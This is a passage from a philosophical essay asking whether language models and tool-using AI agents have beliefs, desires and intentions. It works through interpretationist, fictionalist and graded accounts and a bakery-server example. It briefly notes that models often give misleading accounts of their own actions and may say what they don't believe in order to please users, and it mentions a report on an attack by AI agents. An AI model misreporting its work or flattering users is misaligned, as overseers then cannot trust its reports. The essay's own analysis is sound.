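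Davidson offers the defender another reply. *AI Wellbeing* counts him among the interpretationists, whose theories it takes to favour attributing beliefs to language agents. Davidson, however, thought that a human being couldn't interpret an artefact unless it resembled a person and had a suitable history. He would say that Ruth never interpreted Tomas and only read English meanings into its letters. On this view, interpretation itself requires a shared world, which is neater than adding a shared world as a separate condition. But the view rests on Davidson's claim about what gives words their meaning, which we have already seen several reasons to doubt.

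Pure interpretationists also need to establish how well attributions of belief predict what language models do. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) allows that a language model could have internal states that are about things and still behave too haphazardly to count as having beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how haphazard this behaviour is by giving language models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf) and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict.

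Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked how likely something was, such as a player's being the werewolf. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote against that player or accept a bet at certain odds. From one set of answers, the researchers inferred a single number between 0 and 1, which they treated as the model's degree of belief, and they used that number to predict the other answers. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed that:

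log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the belief

Here *a* sets how strong the belief has to be before "yes" becomes the more likely answer, and *b* sets how sharply the answers change around that point. For example, if *a* is 0 and *b* is 3, a model with a degree of belief of 0.6 would say "yes" about 77% of the time, and one with 0.9 would almost always do so.

This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions ranked the answers correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons, where guessing would get half of them right. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. So a strong model that thinks a player is probably the werewolf also tends to vote and bet that way, and one number captures most of this.

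These problems were narrow, each with one unknown that had two possible answers. Smolin and Wilder also set aside whether interpretationism is true. Still, the result supports pure interpretationists, because it shows that we can predict what a system without a body will do by attributing beliefs to it, even on questions it hasn't yet answered. It won't persuade anyone who also requires a shared world.

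*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) relies instead on cases in which a language model refers to something by a new name. According to the paper, beliefs, desires and intentions explain these cases more easily than the details of the model's workings do. It concludes that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have these states. As with the werewolf results, someone who gives interpretationism no credence can ignore the conclusion.

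The case also raises the question of who has the belief. The same language model may be writing to thousands of people, but only the instance with Ruth's letters has information about her train. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs can change considerably as it reasons through a case, so they think it is sometimes useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from those of the underlying model. If anything believes that Ruth's train was cancelled, it is Tomas, not the model Tomas runs on.

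### Useful to whom?

Van Dijk and colleagues hold that attributing a mental state is justified if it has practical value, so Ruth would not need to worry about any of this. Saying what a chatbot "knows" or "wants" helps people phrase their requests, explain its mistakes and judge how far to trust it. Attributing desires to a Mars rover doesn't help engineers land it, because physical models serve them better.

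Van Dijk and colleagues add that scientists may need more than everyday users do. A scientific account of language models should also fit with other accepted theories, cover a wide range of cases and be reasonably simple. Attributing beliefs to a model may not fit well with what neuroscientists say about mental states in the brain, for example. So Ruth can be entitled to say that Tomas believes her train was cancelled, while a researcher studying the underlying model avoids saying so. Van Dijk and colleagues insist that the researcher's reason shouldn't be that Tomas lacks "real" beliefs.

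This is a sensible account of why people in different jobs talk differently, but as an account of justification, it justifies too many attributions. Van Dijk and colleagues count consolation and a sense of relationship as kinds of practical value, though they stress that they aren't recommending such uses of chatbots. Suppose it comforts Ruth to think that Tomas misses her between letters, even though nothing is running then. Her comfort gives her a reason to want Tomas to miss her, but no reason to think that it does.

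They could drop consolation and count only prediction and explanation. That would deal with the case, but Ruth's justification would then depend on whether she has understood what Tomas is like, which is the question they hoped to avoid. They also say in a footnote that their account isn't meant to be normative, so they aren't claiming that people should make mental models of language models. Yet elsewhere they say that such attributions can be justified. Explaining why people find a way of talking useful doesn't show that they are right to talk that way.

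### Playing along

Ruth could also keep writing to Tomas as a character. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) argues that most chatbot users already do this. Mallory starts from the view that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless, because chatbots lack the intentions, the causal links to things and the ability to follow conventions that major theories of meaning require. But the words have meaning within a game of make-believe, just as a doll is a baby within a child's game.

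Clark and Fischer say something similar about robots, but Mallory is more interested in how we can learn from such a game. If someone says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot and learns where a real town is. In the same way, a person can pretend that Siri has told her when a film starts, and arrive at the cinema on time.

Mallory also defends Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA, the program he had created. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory points out that if she had really believed she was talking to an intelligent being, she would have believed a great deal more, including that she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life. She might have worried about switching it off at night. More likely, she was caught up in a game and wanted some privacy.

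On this account, Ruth's attributions change completely when the site owner tells her the truth. Before that she wasn't pretending, and Mallory accepts that people who sincerely think they are talking to a person are simply mistaken. Afterwards she can say that Tomas remembers the gasworks in the way we say Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. The account describes her claim about the gasworks very well.

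Shevlin points out that when an actor plays an angry man, the character's behaviour makes sense because a real person with real intentions is deciding what an angry man would do. If nothing behind Tomas has beliefs or intentions, it is hard to see why treating Tomas as if it had them predicts its letters so well. The usual answer is that a language model pieces together patterns from human writing. Shevlin compares this to "exquisite corpse", a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a text after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result makes sense although nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison fits early language models but not current ones, which keep up a stable character and take in new information.

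Mallory could reply that a pocket calculator also gives us real knowledge when we pretend that it answers our questions. But a calculator is useful because something inside it reliably tracks the sum. If something inside Tomas reliably tracks whether Ruth's train ran, that part isn't make-believe, and we would need a further reason not to call it a belief. Mallory limits his account to the chatbots of 2023 and allows that later systems might not fit it.

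### More or less a belief

Shevlin proposes that we stop asking whether Tomas has the belief or not. He suggests that belief varies along several dimensions, such as how far a state responds to evidence, how widely the system uses it in reasoning and how much emotion comes with it. Human beliefs differ in these ways too. For example, someone may hold a religious conviction for life and suffer if they lost it, but forget where they put their glasses within an hour.

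He also mentions Capgras delusion, in which a patient is convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative. Such patients often can't explain who did this or why. The philosopher Andy Egan has suggested that delusions of this kind are halfway between belief and imagination.

By these measures, Tomas's state about the train does fairly well. It came from Ruth's letter, and it affects Tomas's questions and advice. It probably involves no emotion, and it will last only as long as the notes do. Dennett's chess computer does much worse, since its "beliefs" are useful only for chess. So on the graded account, Ruth can keep some of what she said about Tomas without treating it like a human friend or crediting every machine with as much.

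The graded account is weakest on the point that matters most to the situatedness argument, which is what it takes for a state to be *about* something. Shevlin deliberately sets that question aside and speaks of content only in an undemanding sense. We can use his dimensions to assess how much a state behaves like a belief that the train was cancelled, but only if we assume that it concerns the train at all. Harnad or Davidson could accept every score and still deny that a system trained only on text has any thoughts about trains. The scores also don't determine how belief-like a state must be before Ruth is justified in calling it a belief, though perhaps "tall" and "bald" have no clear threshold either.

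Grading also helps the defender of the requirement. Davidson thought that thoughtfulness comes in degrees, as it does in a growing child, and that large differences in what two creatures can perceive limit how far they can understand each other. Contact with a shared world could be one more dimension, on which a human pen friend scores high and Tomas scores low. Such contact would then no longer be required for belief, since a low score on one dimension doesn't rule a belief out. But Tomas's low score would explain why Ruth should trust its advice about refunds more than its description of the rain in Brno.

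## Can a system without a robot body perceive and act enough to have beliefs?

Tomas could only read and answer letters. Many systems built on language models can now also look at images, search the web, run code and operate a computer. According to Premise 3 of the situatedness argument, sharing a world requires a body, so a defender of the argument has to explain what a body would give these systems that they still lack.

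A body does at least five jobs that seem to matter for belief:

- It supplies fresh evidence about how things are now.
- It allows checking, because a creature in doubt can look again or try another sense.
- It gives actions consequences that the creature then has to deal with.
- It gives the creature something at stake, since a body can starve or get hurt.
- It makes behaviour open to others, who can see what the creature is doing and often what it has noticed.

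### A freezer and a server

The idea that software could do some of this is more than thirty years old. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, described a software robot, or "softbot". Its sensors were the internet's search and directory services, and it acted through commands for sending mail, moving files and logging in to other computers. Oren Etzioni had argued in *Intelligence without Robots* that such software lets researchers study problems like planning with incomplete information without first working out the mechanics of sight and movement. An agent with incomplete information often has to find something out, as Shanahan's friend did with the pot.

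Suppose Priya runs a bakery that takes orders through a website. She asks her assistant, Dan, whether the freezer in the cellar is running. She also asks an AI agent whether the server, the program that sends the website's pages to customers, is running. The agent is a language model that can type commands on a computer and read the results. Dan and the agent each tell her that everything was working this morning, and then they check.

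| Step | Dan and the freezer | The agent and the server |
|---|---|---|
| Old information | He heard it humming at nine | A log shows it running at nine |
| First look | Goes to the cellar and hears nothing | Requests a page and gets no reply |
| Ruling out another cause | Tries the cellar light, in case the power is off | Requests a page from another website, in case its own connection has failed |
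| Closer look | Opens the lid and feels soft ice cream | Logs in to the machine and finds that the program has stopped |
| Revised report | "It's off" | "It's down" |
| Action | Pushes the plug back in | Restarts the program |
| Checking the result | Hears the motor start | Requests the page again and gets it |

Both reports depended on the state of the thing they described, unlike ChatGPT's answer about Josh's marble. The agent would have given a different answer if the server had replied. It received text, but nobody wrote that text to tell it about the server.

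Priya can also disagree with the agent. She might open the website on her phone, see a page, and say that the server is fine. When she reloads the page, it fails, and she realises that her phone had shown her a saved copy. She and the agent each had a separate causal connection to the same server, as Davidson's triangle requires, and Priya discovered that she was mistaken.

Dan still learns much more from his trip than the agent learns from the commands it runs. He might notice a puddle or a mouse that nobody asked him about. The agent gets only the results of its commands, so if the server's building were flooding, it might know only that some machines had stopped responding. It therefore has far less basis for beliefs about that building than Dan has for beliefs about the cellar, but this is no reason to deny that it believes the server is down.

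### Which tools do which jobs?

Operating a computer is only one way of doing these jobs without a robot. The table compares it with four others.

| | Fresh evidence | Checking | Consequences | Something at stake | Open to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image input | Of what someone shows it | Only by asking for another picture | None by itself | No | Others can see the picture |
| Web search | Of what people have published | By comparing sources | Very few | No | If it keeps a record |
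| Running code | About data and programs | Yes, by running it again | Changes to files | No | Others can run the same code |
| Operating a computer | Of whatever the computer can reach | Yes | Emails, purchases, repairs | Not by itself | If it keeps a record |
| Simulated body | Of the simulation | Yes, inside it | Inside it | Only if someone builds it in | To people who can watch or enter |

A simulated body is the closest substitute for a real one, but it mostly helps a system form beliefs about the simulation. An avatar can look into a virtual pot and find that it is empty, but it learns nothing about the pot in Priya's kitchen. An agent with no body could check a temperature sensor there. For sharing a world with us, a connection to real objects can therefore be more useful than a simulated body.

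None of the tools gives a system a stake in what happens, and this is the defender's best remaining argument. Sensing and acting can't be enough for belief, though. A programmer could write a few lines of code that request the bakery's page every minute and restart the server if no reply comes. This program gets fresh evidence and its actions have consequences, yet hardly anyone would say it believes the server is down.

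### What the explanation needs

The philosopher Christian List offers a way to distinguish the agent from the monitoring program. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, he tests whether a system is an intentional agent, one that can act on beliefs and desires, by asking whether we need to treat it as one to explain what it does. Intentional agency is the first of his three conditions for free will, along with having alternatives to choose from and having control over the resulting actions.

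Unlike Dennett, List treats the need for such an explanation as evidence of agency, not as part of its definition. He sees no need to treat a chess computer as a choice-making agent, because we can explain it at least as simply without doing so. The same goes for the monitoring program.

The agent is harder to explain that way because nobody has written down what it will do if the login fails or the disk is full. To predict that, Priya has to consider what it is trying to achieve and what it has found out so far.

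List also says that a mental state makes the difference to an action when the agent wouldn't act without the state, and would still act with it if the circumstances were slightly different. Someone could test both conditions in the server example by checking whether the agent would have left the program alone if the page had loaded, and whether it would still have restarted the program if the error message had been worded differently. If the agent restarts the program whenever anyone mentions servers, the belief doesn't explain the restart.

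The test does not require a body. On List's account, it does not require consciousness either, which he treats as a separate question. Fuchs would reject that separation because he ties intentional states to conscious experience.

### Looking inside the model

Examining a model's internal workings might settle the matter. In the 2026 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representing the world. For example, an internal state should carry information about something and affect what the system does.

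One of their main examples is a language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the rules or the board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity alone whether each of the board's 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model played just as well in games that started with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training.

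This is good evidence that a system can represent something it has never perceived. However, the moves in an Othello game determine where every piece is, so the model could keep track of the board from the text it received, without any senses. No text in a model's training determines whether Priya's server will be running this afternoon, so the agent still needed a way to look.

Goldstein and Levinstein also report a less favorable view, held by some researchers, that the Othello model relies on thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the five conditions to some degree, though Goldstein and Levinstein think language models meet them much more fully. They accept that having beliefs also requires stable dispositions to act.

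Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes alone could ever establish that a system has beliefs. They point out that people often accept things they don't believe, as when a builder plans for a wet summer without expecting one. Acceptance guides action much as belief does, so a probe might detect the same thing in both cases. The difference shows in behaviour, because a belief should follow the evidence and stay the same across situations, while acceptance depends on the practical purpose.

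Suppose Priya runs a drill and tells the agent to treat the server as down. If the agent merely accepts this, it will go back to treating the server as running when she ends the drill, even though nothing about the server has changed. An agent that believed the server was down would keep thinking so until a check showed it was running. Priya needs to watch what the agent does after the drill to find out which kind she has.

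Intentions raise a similar difficulty. Friedman and Duede discuss work by Williams on how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The model can choose a final word such as "hat" in advance, but the rival "cat" continues to influence the line. Williams took this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its plan the way people are. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup plan in mind and choose first steps that leave it open. That seems right, and one rhyme isn't enough evidence to decide between these interpretations.

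Friedman and Duede describe an experiment by Geng and colleagues (2025) as an example of the behavioural research they want. Language models said whether single-use plastics should be banned, then used a software tool to choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated such questions or read about them, both their answers and their choices shifted. We would expect this match between answers and choices if the models had beliefs. But choosing utensils is a very limited kind of action for a system that will never use them, and the models might have just gone along with whatever they had read last. Friedman and Duede themselves say that we can describe the result without mentioning beliefs.

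They also warn that language models often give misleading accounts of what they have done. Priya should therefore rely not on the agent's summary but on the record of its commands, which shows exactly which checks it ran. She has no such record of Dan, who could have waited at the top of the cellar stairs and claimed he had looked.

### Agents that write software

Agents that write software now provide much richer evidence about action than conversations do. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how these agents divide a large task into parts, change code in many files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Many write out a plan and then follow it. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's requirements and an intention to carry out its plan. Investigators also attribute motives to agents when something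 goes wrong, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did in its August 2026 report on an attack by OpenAI agents.

Goldstein and Levinstein still think the question is open, and give three reasons for caution. The agent's goals come from the user. Each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. The philosopher Raphaël Millière has also argued that training gives models shallow tendencies that vary with the wording of a request.

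The point about goals isn't very persuasive, since Dan went down to the cellar only because Priya asked him to. The lack of memory isn't decisive either, because someone with severe amnesia can look out of the window and believe that it's raining. Developers can also give an agent notes that last from one session to the next.

Shallow tendencies are a more serious problem. If a small change in Priya's wording determined whether the agent repaired the server or ignored it, she would have no stable desire to attribute to it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might produce a separate agent with its own goals. Alternatively, a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation and sometimes lead the model to say what it doesn't believe. But because a wish to please could explain almost any answer, researchers would need to test for it in cases where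 the truth is unwelcome, such as when the server is broken and Priya obviously hopes for good news.

### Many beliefs and one desire

Keith Frankish, in *What are large language models doing?* (2024), reaches a divided verdict on chatbots that only exchange text. He adopts Dennett's approach because it is generous to them. When he asked ChatGPT where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, it said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan who wanted to see where he was married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married there. In another trial it said Paris, so the belief wasn't entirely stable.

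He is much less willing to attribute desires to chatbots. People want to inform or comfort one another because they are social creatures with needs, and a chatbot has no needs that talking could meet. So he attributes just one basic desire to it: to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player receives text and has to produce replies that would be cooperative in a human conversation. He concludes that chatbots are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs but hardly any desires.

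Frankish argues that we shouldn't say people are only playing the chat game too, because what they say fits into a vast web of other things they do. The bakery's agent also does more than talk. A desire to play the chat game would explain why it replied "It's down", but not why it restarted the server. To predict the restart, Priya has to suppose that the agent wants the website to work, even if only as a way of completing the task she set.

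Frankish could say that restarting the server is just another move in the game, because commands are text too. But a player succeeds at this game only if customers can place orders again, so playing it is very hard to distinguish from doing a job.

The agent also raises a problem for another of his claims. He suspects that we could equally well describe ChatGPT as believing that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, or that the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good one to use. Both descriptions predict the same replies. But the same two kinds of description predict different actions by the agent, because believing that "The server is down" is a good sentence to write gives it no reason to restart anything.

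### Borrowing the user's body

Perhaps even a text-only chatbot has a body of sorts. In the Donders Institute's *But aren’t the Chatbots already embodied?*, Siddharth Chaturvedi argues that chatbots sense and act through their users. People change things in the world by following a chatbot's advice, and these changes eventually show up in the data that developers use to train the next model. He calls this "proxy embodiment" and accepts that the loop is slow.

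If he is right, Premise 4, that chatbots have no body, is false, and Premise 3 could still be true. But the loop he describes does very little of what a body does. If a chatbot gives Dan bad advice about the freezer, word of the result may reach a later model, mixed in with everything else people wrote that year, but it never reaches the chatbot that advised him. If that loop counted as a body, a cookbook would have one too, because readers try the recipes and complain, and the publisher corrects the next edition.

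A quicker loop is more useful, as when a chatbot asks someone to look in a pot and changes its answer after she says the pot is empty. She is looking on its behalf, although she can also refuse, make a mistake or lie. The chatbot can at least ask for the evidence it needs. A defender of the body requirement can fairly point out that this check still depends on somebody's body, but the agent's check on the server didn't.

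### What the defender can still say

The defender can still point out that none of the tools gave the system anything at stake. Goldstein and Levinstein quote a definition by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that ties belief to desire. Roughly, someone who believes that the freezer is off is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if it were off. On this view, a system without desires has no beliefs either. If desires require bodily needs, then beliefs require a body.

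To build a machine with general intelligence, Frankish would first make social robots with needs and goals of their own, and add language later. But he also credits a chess computer with a desire to play chess, although it has no needs, so his account doesn't make needs a condition of every desire. Stalnaker's definition doesn't mention needs either. People want many things that do nothing for their bodies, such as finishing a crossword. Someone who thinks desires depend on needs may reply that only creatures with needs could come to want such things, but that claim requires a separate argument.

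A system could also have something to lose without having a body. Ma and Narayanan's money-earning agent might have to pay for its own computing time and stop running if it couldn't. Its survival would then depend on being right about what customers wanted. Fuchs would say survival still couldn't matter to it without experience, but he doesn't think a robot body supplies experience either.

Dan and the agent also differ in accountability. If Dan lies about the freezer, Priya can reproach him, and he may lose his job. She can stop using the agent, but she can't make it answer for what it said. As Fenoglio says, though, this sort of standing doesn't come from having a body, and companies seem to support his view. List regards companies as agents in their own right, and a company can break a promise and lose a lawsuit without having a body of its own. But companies depend on employees who have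 bodies, so the comparison doesn't show that a wholly artificial system could have the same standing.

Finally, a body gives Dan a lasting point of view. He is in one place at a time, he remembers the cellar when he comes back upstairs, and he will be at the bakery tomorrow. The agent may last for only one session, while other copies of the same model work for other people. List compares systems that act only when prompted to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant. The comparison suits an agent that keeps its notes, but an agent that loses them doesn't resume with its past intact, as an animal does.

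This hardly affects the belief that the server is down now. It matters more for intentions, which often concern the future. Suppose the agent tells Priya that it will check the server again at six, but its session ends at five. If it has scheduled the check and left a note explaining what to look for, a new session can do the check at six, and Priya can rely on the agent much as she would rely on Dan. If it has done neither, nothing will happen at six, and she would be wrong to plan her evening around its intention to check.
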